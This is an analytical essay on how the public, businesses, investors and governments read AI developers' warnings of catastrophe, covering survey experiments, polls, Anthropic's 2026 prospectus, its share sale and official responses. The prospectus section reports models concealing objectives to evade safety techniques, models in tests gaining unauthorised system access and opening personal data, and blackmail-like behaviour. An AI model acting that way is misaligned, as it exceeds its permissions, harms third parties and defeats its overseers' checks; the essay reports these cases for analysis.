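No published experiment seems to have shown people an announcement that a developer is withholding a model, then measured whether they thought the model was more capable or wanted to use it. None seems to have compared how much people believe the same AI warning when it is attributed to a company, a scientist or a government. The best available evidence is about news stories on AI in general.

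*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

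Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three or four of those would look true by chance even if all were false.

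This result gives the advertising view modest support, because people who read about catastrophic AI came away thinking that AI can do more, at least in one respect. But participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing the described issue", so their answers may partly reflect how probable they thought a catastrophe was. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi suspected that the measure conflated likelihood and impact. The measure also concerned AI's ability to do harm, and someone could become more convinced that AI might escape human control without becoming more willing to pay $20 a month for a chatbot.

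A live audience changed its views more in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed people at a Harvard book talk that included a conversation between two sides. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe if advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who already knew the subject well changed their minds less. The survey had no comparison group, and the audience was hardly a cross-section of the public, since its median estimate started at 50%. The survey does show that a long argument can shift people who are willing to sit through one, though most people get their warnings from headlines.

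Warnings about extinction may worry people less than warnings about lost jobs, mental health or damaged relationships. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* after testing messages on 1,063 people. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public over AI, which gives them a practical reason to get the answer right but also a stake in the subject. If they are right, a developer that simply wanted to frighten voters into demanding regulation would talk mostly about jobs. Developers do talk about jobs, but some of their best-known statements centre on extinction.

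None of this separates the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer by randomly assigning AI experts to read one of four passages, including one by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI. But the passages differed in their arguments as well as in their writers' reputations, so comparing them can't show which of the two affected the reader.

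Researchers could run a better test fairly easily by describing one model to everyone, with the same test scores, and varying only the announcement. Some participants would read that the developer had released the model, some that it had withheld the model because of the danger, and some that it had withheld the model because of a shortage of computers. The last group is needed because people might want a scarce product whatever the reason for the scarcity. Participants would then rate the model's ability, the company's honesty and their own interest in buying. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1, the researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group, or 750 altogether, to detect a difference of 0.25 points. They would also repeat the questions two weeks later, in case Steinhart and colleagues are right about delay.

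### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already causes. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop discussing AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Hanna and Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. Critics often add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than a biased hiring tool they have already sold.

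One version of the complaint holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and that this distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both claims. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry about existential risk. More investment also need not mean less attention to present harms, because it puts AI products in front of many more people who can complain about them. The paper allows that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that damage their brands.

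In the experiments, reading about catastrophe did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. The best evidence that it did came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. In the first, catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. Whatever they had read, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

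Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that frightening headlines don't crowd out people's other worries, at least after a single reading. The more serious version of the complaint concerns institutions, because legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited budgets, even if one person can worry about many things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes this distinction. It compares Hoes and Gilardi's results with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms out of view. Testing that argument would require tracking hearings, grants and regulators' staff time, which can't be done with a survey.

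### What the polls ask

By autumn 2026 most Americans were worried about AI. The figures below come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AP-NORC survey described in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), and the Reuters/Ipsos survey described in Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026).

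| Poll | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Concern that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Trust in "the leaders of AI companies" | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| AP-NORC, 8 October | Pace of AI's development | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |
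| Reuters/Ipsos, 22 September | Worry that AI companies "haven't gone far enough" to prevent serious harm to society | Worried 73% |

People can agree with AI companies' warnings without having been persuaded by them. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) interpreted a Politico poll from September as showing that most Americans believed AI leaders who said their technology could destroy humanity. But Americans had also heard about the dangers of AI from scientists, films and politicians, and that summer from news of AI agents attacking Hugging Face.

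In the Quinnipiac figures, 73% of people were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% must therefore have been in both groups, which is about two-thirds of the people who were concerned. Something other than confidence in the companies probably persuaded them.

People who distrust a company may still believe its warnings. If a tobacco executive says that smoking is deadly, even people who think the executive is a liar may believe it, because it seems an odd thing to lie about. Others might conclude that the industry is reckless for selling cigarettes. A poll showing low trust in AI companies could therefore include both people who think the companies are inventing the danger and people who think the companies are creating it.

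No poll seems to have asked directly whether people think AI companies' warnings are sincere. The closest is Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026), which asked people to respond to Elon Musk's warning about AI as an existential danger. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Respondents evidently could judge the warning separately from Musk himself, but he is too famous and divisive for their answers to be a good guide to how people see other executives.

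Other polls cover related subjects. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about the leaders of "major AI companies" without mentioning warnings. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that people saw a range of reasons why AI companies encourage the use of AI, from making everyday tasks easier to replacing workers. That question concerns the companies' promotion of AI rather than their warnings. A more useful question would describe a company that withholds a model and ask whether it mainly believes the model is dangerous, wants publicity or wants to influence the law. People should be able to choose more than one answer, because all three could be true.

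Fear of extinction also seems to have little effect on how most people rank political issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Some may have thought that politicians couldn't do much about extinction, or that it was a long way off. Others may have agreed with an alarming statement only because an interviewer put it to them.

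Six months of dramatic warnings did not clearly change what people expected from AI in their own lives, either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do them more harm than good day to day, little different from the result in March. Between the two polls, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and Coxon resigned. Over a longer period, Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost returning to the 40% of 2023. The two high points coincided with the extinction statement in 2023 and the withheld models in 2026. But ChatGPT also reached most people in 2023, and worry about jobs was growing in 2026, so the warnings may have had little to do with it.

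### Fear, trust and sales

Developers' warnings have not won over the general public. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that describing AI as immensely powerful and dangerous works for raising money but is "a scary pitch to consumers". It cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively, a smaller share than for ICE, the federal immigration agency. Semafor reports that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

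This counts against the simplest form of the advertising view, but not decisively, because people often use products from companies they dislike. A person might tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity and then ask a chatbot to plan a holiday. The warning might even have influenced which chatbot they chose. Polls about AI in general can't detect such an effect, because a warning could lower opinions of the whole industry while improving the position of the company that gave it. To detect it, researchers would have to compare how many customers each developer gained or lost after a warning.

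The polls are also relevant to the idea that companies use fear to get the regulation they want. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But people who distrust the companies may not want them to help write the standards. In a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, technology companies ranked fourth among those who should decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies.

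A warning that made people trust its author could reduce support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulating it, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that gaining people's trust would change their views on policy. But they suggest that a developer would have trouble using one message both to look responsible and to create demand for strict rules. Fear of AI would lead to more support for regulation if people also distrusted AI developers, but no developer would want to be distrusted.

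### Business customers

Businesses have more reason than the public to welcome a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank thinks it has a 2% chance each year of a cyberattack that would cost it $100 million. A tool that halves the chance is worth $1 million a year to the bank. If an AI developer then announces that models can now break into most networks, and the bank raises its estimate to 5%, the same tool is worth $2.5 million a year, even though the bank doesn't think the tool works any better.

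This differs from the usual form of the advertising view, in which a warning sells a model by making it seem powerful. It also benefits anyone who sells protection. A bank alarmed by Anthropic's announcement could buy security software from OpenAI or from a company that makes no AI models, so the developer that gives the warning alone suffers any bad publicity but shares the extra sales with its competitors. The warning is most profitable for a developer whose own product is, or seems to be, the only good defence. Restricted access through a programme such as Project Glasswing can help make it seem so.

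Businesses may also prefer a developer with a reputation for caution. Amodei has said that Anthropic's emphasis on safety assures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors', according to Fortune (2026). Amodei is selling these models, and customers might give other reasons for buying them, such as price or programming ability. His explanation is still plausible, because an unreliable model may leak a business's data or get it into trouble with regulators.

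Corporate buyers usually worry about much smaller risks than the ones in Amodei's essays. A company's lawyers want to know whether an agent will stay within its instructions and keep customers' records private, and they have little professional interest in whether its successors will take over the internet. A developer can be good at preventing one kind of harm and bad at preventing the other, but buyers may treat "safety" as a single quality and assume that a developer worried about extinction is also careful with business records. If so, warnings about catastrophe could help sell ordinary office software even if they don't convince anyone that the model is powerful.

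The same reputation can put off other customers, such as biologists frustrated by Anthropic's strict safeguards. A hospital's legal department and its research laboratory might therefore take opposite views of the same developer.

An organisation may also want early use of a restricted model because criminals and competitors don't have it, an advantage that shrinks as access widens. That advantage could lead it to accept terms it would otherwise refuse. For Glasswing's members, the best evidence of their motives would be what they did once they had used up their free allowance and similar models were on general sale. Those who paid to continue presumably found the model useful, while those who left had probably valued the head start or joined because Anthropic was paying.

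Purchasing records could also help separate the effect of a warning from the effect of a good product. A developer that withholds an impressive model usually sells other impressive models, so either could explain a rise in orders after the announcement. The clearest comparison would be between customers who asked for the restricted model and got it, and similar customers whom the developer turned away. If the customers who were turned away also bought more of the developer's ordinary models, the announcement probably worked as an advertisement.

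## How investors read warnings

Investors hear the same warnings as customers, and share prices make their reactions easier to measure. In October 2026 investors also received a warning that customers don't get, in the prospectus Anthropic had to publish before it could sell shares to the public. American law required the prospectus to explain how buyers of the shares might lose money.

### Why a prospectus contains warnings

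The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC rules call for a section on the important factors that make the investment "speculative or risky". If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a short summary.

Under section 11 of the Act, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a false statement about something important, or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares (the underwriters) are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly. Suppose Anthropic had concealed a serious accident, and its shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $50 when the news came out. Buyers could claim up to $33 a share. For all 1.127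 billion shares in the sale, that would come to $37 billion, minus any part of the fall that the company could prove had another cause.

Overstating a risk carries no penalty comparable to the one for omitting it, because investors who lose nothing have nothing to claim. A required warning is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than a voluntary one. After Hubinger publicly estimated the risk of extinction, leaving the subject out of the prospectus would have given any shareholder who lost money an obvious complaint, whatever the directors believed. Suppose a company that believes in the danger would include the warning 99% of the time, and one that doesn't would include it 90% of the time. A reader who was 50% sure that the company believes in the danger should be only about 52% sure after seeing the warning.

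The law punishes some insincerity. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in a registration statement can be false if the company never held it, but not merely because it proves wrong. A plaintiff would have to show what the directors really thought, whereas statements about past events are easier to check. In cases against Alphabet and Facebook, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing something as merely possible when it has already happened. A company whose models have misbehaved therefore has a strong legal reason to disclose it.

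Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) considered how lawyers would describe the end of civilisation, which it called "a doozy of a risk factor", and attempted a draft of the passage. The State of AI, an online publication, argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years and had helped to set its products apart. Anthropic's officers and directors would now have to sign a document about that risk. Their signatures increased the liability for a false statement, but also gave lawyers a reason to choose wording that nobody could prove false.

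### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, had 38 pages of risk factors in a filing of more than 250 pages. The word counts below come from Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

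| Company | Pages of risk factors | Share of the document | Words of risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 93 | 28% | 69,800 |
| SpaceX | 38 | About 15% | – |
| Quantinuum | – | – | 50,400 |
| Meta | – | – | 15,600 |

The length of a risk-factors section is a poor guide to how dangerous a company considers its product. Quantinuum's runs to 50,400 words, though quantum computers are not considered a threat to human survival. Much of Anthropic's covers ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff or depending on a few large customers. Meta's word count dates from 2012, when the company was called Facebook.

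The unusual passages in Anthropic's S-1 are about the technology. The company wrote that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that some people "within our organization" share this concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An accident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

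Other passages describe past events. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The company also wrote that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail. These warnings are more credible because they are specific and buyers could sue if they were false.

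Mills points to a conflict between capability and safety. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best models, and that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Some facts behind this warning are also selling points. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code, which investors might welcome because it speeds up work. But Claude also does some of the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment.

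Mills called the risk factors the wildest in the history of such sales, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought them too mild. He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his view, the company wanted a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, so "could pose" is a cautious summary of what he says elsewhere.

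Mowshowitz's reading counts somewhat against the view that warnings of catastrophe are mainly advertising aimed at investors. If they were, Anthropic would have had most reason to make them vivid in this document, just before it asked the public for more money than any company had ever raised. But lawyers had more control over this document than over Amodei's essays, where investors could still read the vivid version. Ortutay still saw a sales pitch in the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential.

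Anthropic also listed its own warnings as a risk. In its IPO filing, quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told investors that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Its examples included selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon. It still expected to continue its political advocacy. At the least, its lawyers thought that speaking out about safety could cost shareholders money.

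Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that Anthropic also wrote that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The four non-profits that sued 17 days later used those statements against the company.

### What the warnings commit Anthropic to

These passages don't oblige Anthropic to do anything about the dangers. A company can warn in a risk factor that its safety measures may fall behind its models, and then let that happen. The warning even makes this less risky for the company, because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to argue that they weren't told.

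Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus covers harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about how its products could harm everyone else. For example, it would have to name who checks the AI's work and state whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti has created a register of 103 AI risks that could supply much of the material, so he is partly recommending his own project. But he is right about the purpose of a prospectus. The law requires one to protect people who buy shares, and bystanders harmed by an AI agent usually aren't among them.

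The lack of commitment also leaves Anthropic free to be more careful than its shareholders would like. It is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders would initially hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily force the company to release a model, and those who have read the prospectus shouldn't be surprised if it doesn't.

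Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had unilaterally delayed its next training run. The prospectus had been a poor guide to what the company would do, though in this case the company was more cautious than expected.

Disclosure can change a company's behaviour without ordering it to do anything. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research on British companies that had to start reporting their greenhouse-gas emissions, which found that they cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Emissions are measured in the same unit every year, so outsiders could see which companies were improving. But Anthropic's warnings contain few figures that a reader could compare with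 next year's.

### Whether investors learn from risk factors

In 2013, the accounting researchers Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu tested whether investors respond to the risk warnings in companies' annual reports by comparing the reports from one year to the next. When a company added more sentences about risk, its share price tended to fluctuate more after the report appeared, more people traded its shares, and analysts' forecasts moved further apart. The researchers inferred that the additions made investors see the company as riskier. The reaction was weaker when a company departed from what others in its industry were writing that year, which the researchers thought consistent with the complaint that much of an individual company's text is boilerplate.

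John Campbell and colleagues (2014) were more positive about the content. They studied the risk factors that the SEC has required in annual reports since 2005, and found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it. Companies also wrote more about the types of risk they faced most, so a company with heavy debts wrote more about its finances. Share prices reflected the information, and the disclosures seemed to narrow the gap between what better-informed and worse-informed investors knew.

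Both studies average over thousands of reports, in which a typical new risk might be a lawsuit or the loss of a supplier. Investors have a lot of experience with such events but none with human extinction, so the results are only moderate evidence that anyone would change their estimate of a share's value after reading about that risk.

Investors can also be slow to notice what companies write. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that companies that substantially changed the wording of their reports later had lower stock returns than those that kept it largely the same. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative about later returns. If investors had read the changes properly, prices would have fallen as soon as the reports came out instead of over the following months. Anthropic had no earlier prospectus to compare with, so the first useful comparison will come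 when it revises these warnings in an annual report.

Most large companies write much less about AI. Saeri and colleagues searched public documents from 200 of them, collected in early 2026, for any mention of 24 types of AI risk. Among the world's 100 largest listed companies, 32% acknowledged none. The researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a plausible range of 54% to 70%. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

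Anthropic's filing looks unusual given these figures, and the law alone doesn't seem to explain why. The comparison is imperfect because the sample excluded unlisted developers, such as Anthropic at the time, and a prospectus is normally more thorough than an annual report. Still, most listed developers had not mentioned that their systems might pursue the wrong goals, and they presumably didn't think the omission would get them into trouble. Anthropic's lawyers may have decided that the filing had to mention this danger because the company's staff had voluntarily warned about it so often.

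### The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that it and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Early news stories reported around $81 billion because they left out 147 million additional shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Even the lower figure beat the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

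Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). By the close, people who bought at the offer price were up 17%, while those who bought at the opening price were down 13%. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% that day.

The warnings didn't prevent the largest share sale in history. The sale isn't evidence that investors thought the warnings were for show, or that the warnings attracted them.

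Anthropic's share price reflected investors' view of the whole company, so it cannot show how much they discounted for danger. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Growth like that could outweigh a large discount for danger. A price of $83 a share, for example, could mean that investors would have paid $100 without the danger and took off $17 because of it, or that they ignored the danger and valued the business at $83. Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without the warnings.

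Most of the warnings were also not new to investors. They had known for years that Anthropic's leaders worried about catastrophe, so any effect on the company's value probably came before the filing. New information about sales did seem to matter. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets' estimate of the company's value fell by about 4% when its third-quarter revenue turned out to have grown by "only" 45% in three months.

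The first-day gain measures how far the underwriters set the price below what people were willing to pay. They usually set it low. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who keeps records of initial public offerings, puts the average first-day gain in the United States since 1980 at about 19%, so Anthropic's 17% was ordinary. The market did badly that day, which makes the gain a little more impressive, but buyers may have wanted shares in any leading AI developer. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) relays the view that the sale would test enthusiasm for AI as a whole. Altman, whose company plans to sell shares in 2027, said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

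The seven technology companies had reason to help Anthropic raise money whatever they thought of its warnings. Anthropic is a large customer that has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, much of which will go to companies like these. Google and Microsoft had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so they knew more than most buyers about what Anthropic could do. That might make them seem better judges than the public, but they had the same reason to help.

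Employees' decisions are no easier to interpret. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has a reason to sell and spend the money, but anyone whose savings are nearly all in one company also has a reason to sell.

The risk of extinction is especially hard to detect in share prices. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. A share in Anthropic that would otherwise be worth $100 is then worth $90, but so is a $100 share in a supermarket chain, because neither would be worth anything if everyone died. Investors therefore have no reason to prefer the supermarket, and holding cash doesn't help either. An investor who is certain of the danger and one who has never heard of it could rationally pay the same price for Anthropic relative to other companies.

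Interest rates would be a better place to look for signs of what investors expect. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expected either extinction or enormous wealth would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. But because both expectations raise rates, it is hard to tell fear from optimism.

Smaller disasters should affect the share price, but only up to a point. If an AI accident did $5 trillion of damage, the shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion could lose at most $1 trillion, because the law doesn't make them pay the rest. They would value the company the same if the expected damage were $50 trillion. A share price can therefore accurately reflect the danger to shareholders while leaving out most of the danger to everyone else.

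### Measuring the effect of one announcement

Economists have a standard method for isolating the effect of a piece of news on a share price, called an event study. It compares the share's actual return on the day of the news with the return that the rest of the market would have predicted. The difference is the abnormal return:

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return that day and *R*ₘ is the market's. The researcher estimates *α* and *β* from the months before the event. *β* measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so a share with a *β* of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. *α* is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and is usually close to zero.

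The Mythos Preview announcement suits this method because other companies' shares were already trading when it came out. Investors also learned about the model twice, first from the leaked draft and then from the launch on 7 April. The table applies the formula to a cybersecurity company with a *β* of 1.2 and a company that sells other business software with a *β* of 1. All the figures are invented, and *α* is zero.

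| Company and event | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, leak | −1.5% | −1.8% | −6.8% | −5.0% |
| Cybersecurity, launch | +2.0% | +2.4% | +1.4% | −1.0% |
| Other software, leak | −1.5% | −1.5% | −3.5% | −2.0% |
| Other software, launch | +2.0% | +2.0% | +2.5% | +0.5% |

In this example, the cybersecurity company's shares rose on the day of the launch, but by less than expected from the overall market's movement, so the abnormal return was negative. A newspaper report that mentioned only the rise would wrongly suggest that the launch had raised the share price.

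Shares also move for no obvious reason. If the cybersecurity company's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days, a fall of 5% is 2.5 standard deviations and probably not chance, but a fall of 1% could easily be chance. Studying more companies helps, but less so if they are similar, because similar companies' shares tend to move together. Suppose 13 cybersecurity companies have an average abnormal return of −3%. If their random movements were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.55%, and the fall would be more than five standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.4 between any two of them, the standard deviation is 1.3%, and the fall is only about 2.2 standard deviations.

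Because of the leak, a study of the launch alone could also miss much of the effect on share prices. Suppose investors believe that a model as capable as Anthropic described would reduce a company's value from $100 to $90, and that the leak raises their estimate of the chance that such a model exists from 20% to 70%. The shares should fall from $98 to $93. If the launch then raises the estimate to 95%, they should fall to $90.50. The launch would account for only a third of the total fall. The launch also revealed which companies would get early access, so a cybersecurity company among the partners might have gained for that reason while its competitors lost.

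Nobody seems to have published a formal event study of either day. The nearest thing is *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (2026), in which the security analyst Mike Privette informally compares the share prices of 13 large cybersecurity companies with AI developers' announcements and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The cybersecurity shares fell in April but were up 64.4% for the year by 2 November. Privette thinks the market had misjudged what AI would mean for the industry.

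The rebound is too large to dismiss, but it can't be credited to Mythos Preview. Random movements accumulate roughly with the square root of the number of days, so a standard deviation of 2% a day becomes about 6% over ten trading days and 29% over the ten months to November. Many other things happened in those months, including a surge in recorded software flaws and several attacks by AI agents.

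A single price movement can easily mislead. Shares in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, fell 7% on 4 June, although Anthropic's announcement had increased demand for security software. Reuters' *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026) attributes the fall to quarterly forecasts that disappointed investors with high expectations. By June the share price already reflected the extra demand investors hoped for, and the company's forecasts fell short of it.

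### Capability, sincerity and share prices

A model that can find and exploit software flaws might hurt cybersecurity companies or help them. Customers could use the model in place of the companies' products, or they could buy more protection because criminals will soon have similar models. The fall in share prices in April fits the first expectation, and the later rise fits the second. Both expectations require investors to believe that the model can do roughly what its developer described. An abnormal return of zero would not prove that investors doubted the developer's description, since the two effects could cancel out.

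Comparing companies within the industry would reveal more than looking at the industry average. If investors took Anthropic's claims seriously, companies that sell tools for finding flaws should have done worse than those that, for example, manage employees' passwords. If both groups fell equally, that would suggest investors had reacted to an alarming headline without thinking much about what the model could do.

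No pattern of this kind would show whether Anthropic was sincere. If investors had learned that withholding the model was the marketing department's idea, but that the model could do everything in the announcement, they would have had the same reason to sell shares in cybersecurity companies. Investors care about how a product will affect profits, and that effect is the same whether the company announcing it is worried, boastful or both.

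Anthropic's share price could provide indirect evidence of whether investors think a safety measure costs the company money. Anthropic had no public share price until November 2026, and the first opportunity to test this came on 30 November, when Amodei announced the six-week delay in training. A fall in the shares, after adjusting for market movements, would suggest that investors saw the delay as a sacrifice. No change would be consistent with the suspicion that the company had given up nothing.

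The effect would be very hard to detect, however. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, which is too short a time to estimate *β* well, though a researcher could use an estimate from similar companies. Investors had also valued the company at $965 billion in May, so even if the delay had cost Anthropic the full $7.5 billion of six weeks' revenue, the shares should have fallen by only about 0.8%, much less than the 3% that newly listed shares can easily move in a day by chance.

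## How governments read warnings

Officials who receive a warning have to decide whether to act on it, sometimes within hours. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the model. In June the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take two newer models off the market. In September President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".

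### The banks in April

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Some people familiar with the meeting thought Powell's presence showed that officials were worried about the whole financial system, and that the meeting had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

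The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. An appeals court declined to suspend the label in the same week as the bank meeting, so one part of the government was treating Anthropic as a threat while another was passing on its warning.

Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision as its own. It had discussed the model's hacking skills with officials before the announcement, so they may have known more than the public did.

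The meeting shows that officials took the warning seriously, but not that they were sure it was true. An official who gave the warning a one-in-ten chance of being right would probably have called the same meeting, because telling a bank to check its defences takes little effort and is sensible advice even if the model turns out to be ordinary.

Authorities in other countries also responded in ways that took little effort. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks that Friday, and the Bank of England planned to meet the heads of banks and insurers. Britain could also check the claims itself through the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

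### The June shutdown

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the adviser David Sacks made sure the order avoided a licensing system, which he thought would help the biggest developers capture their regulator.

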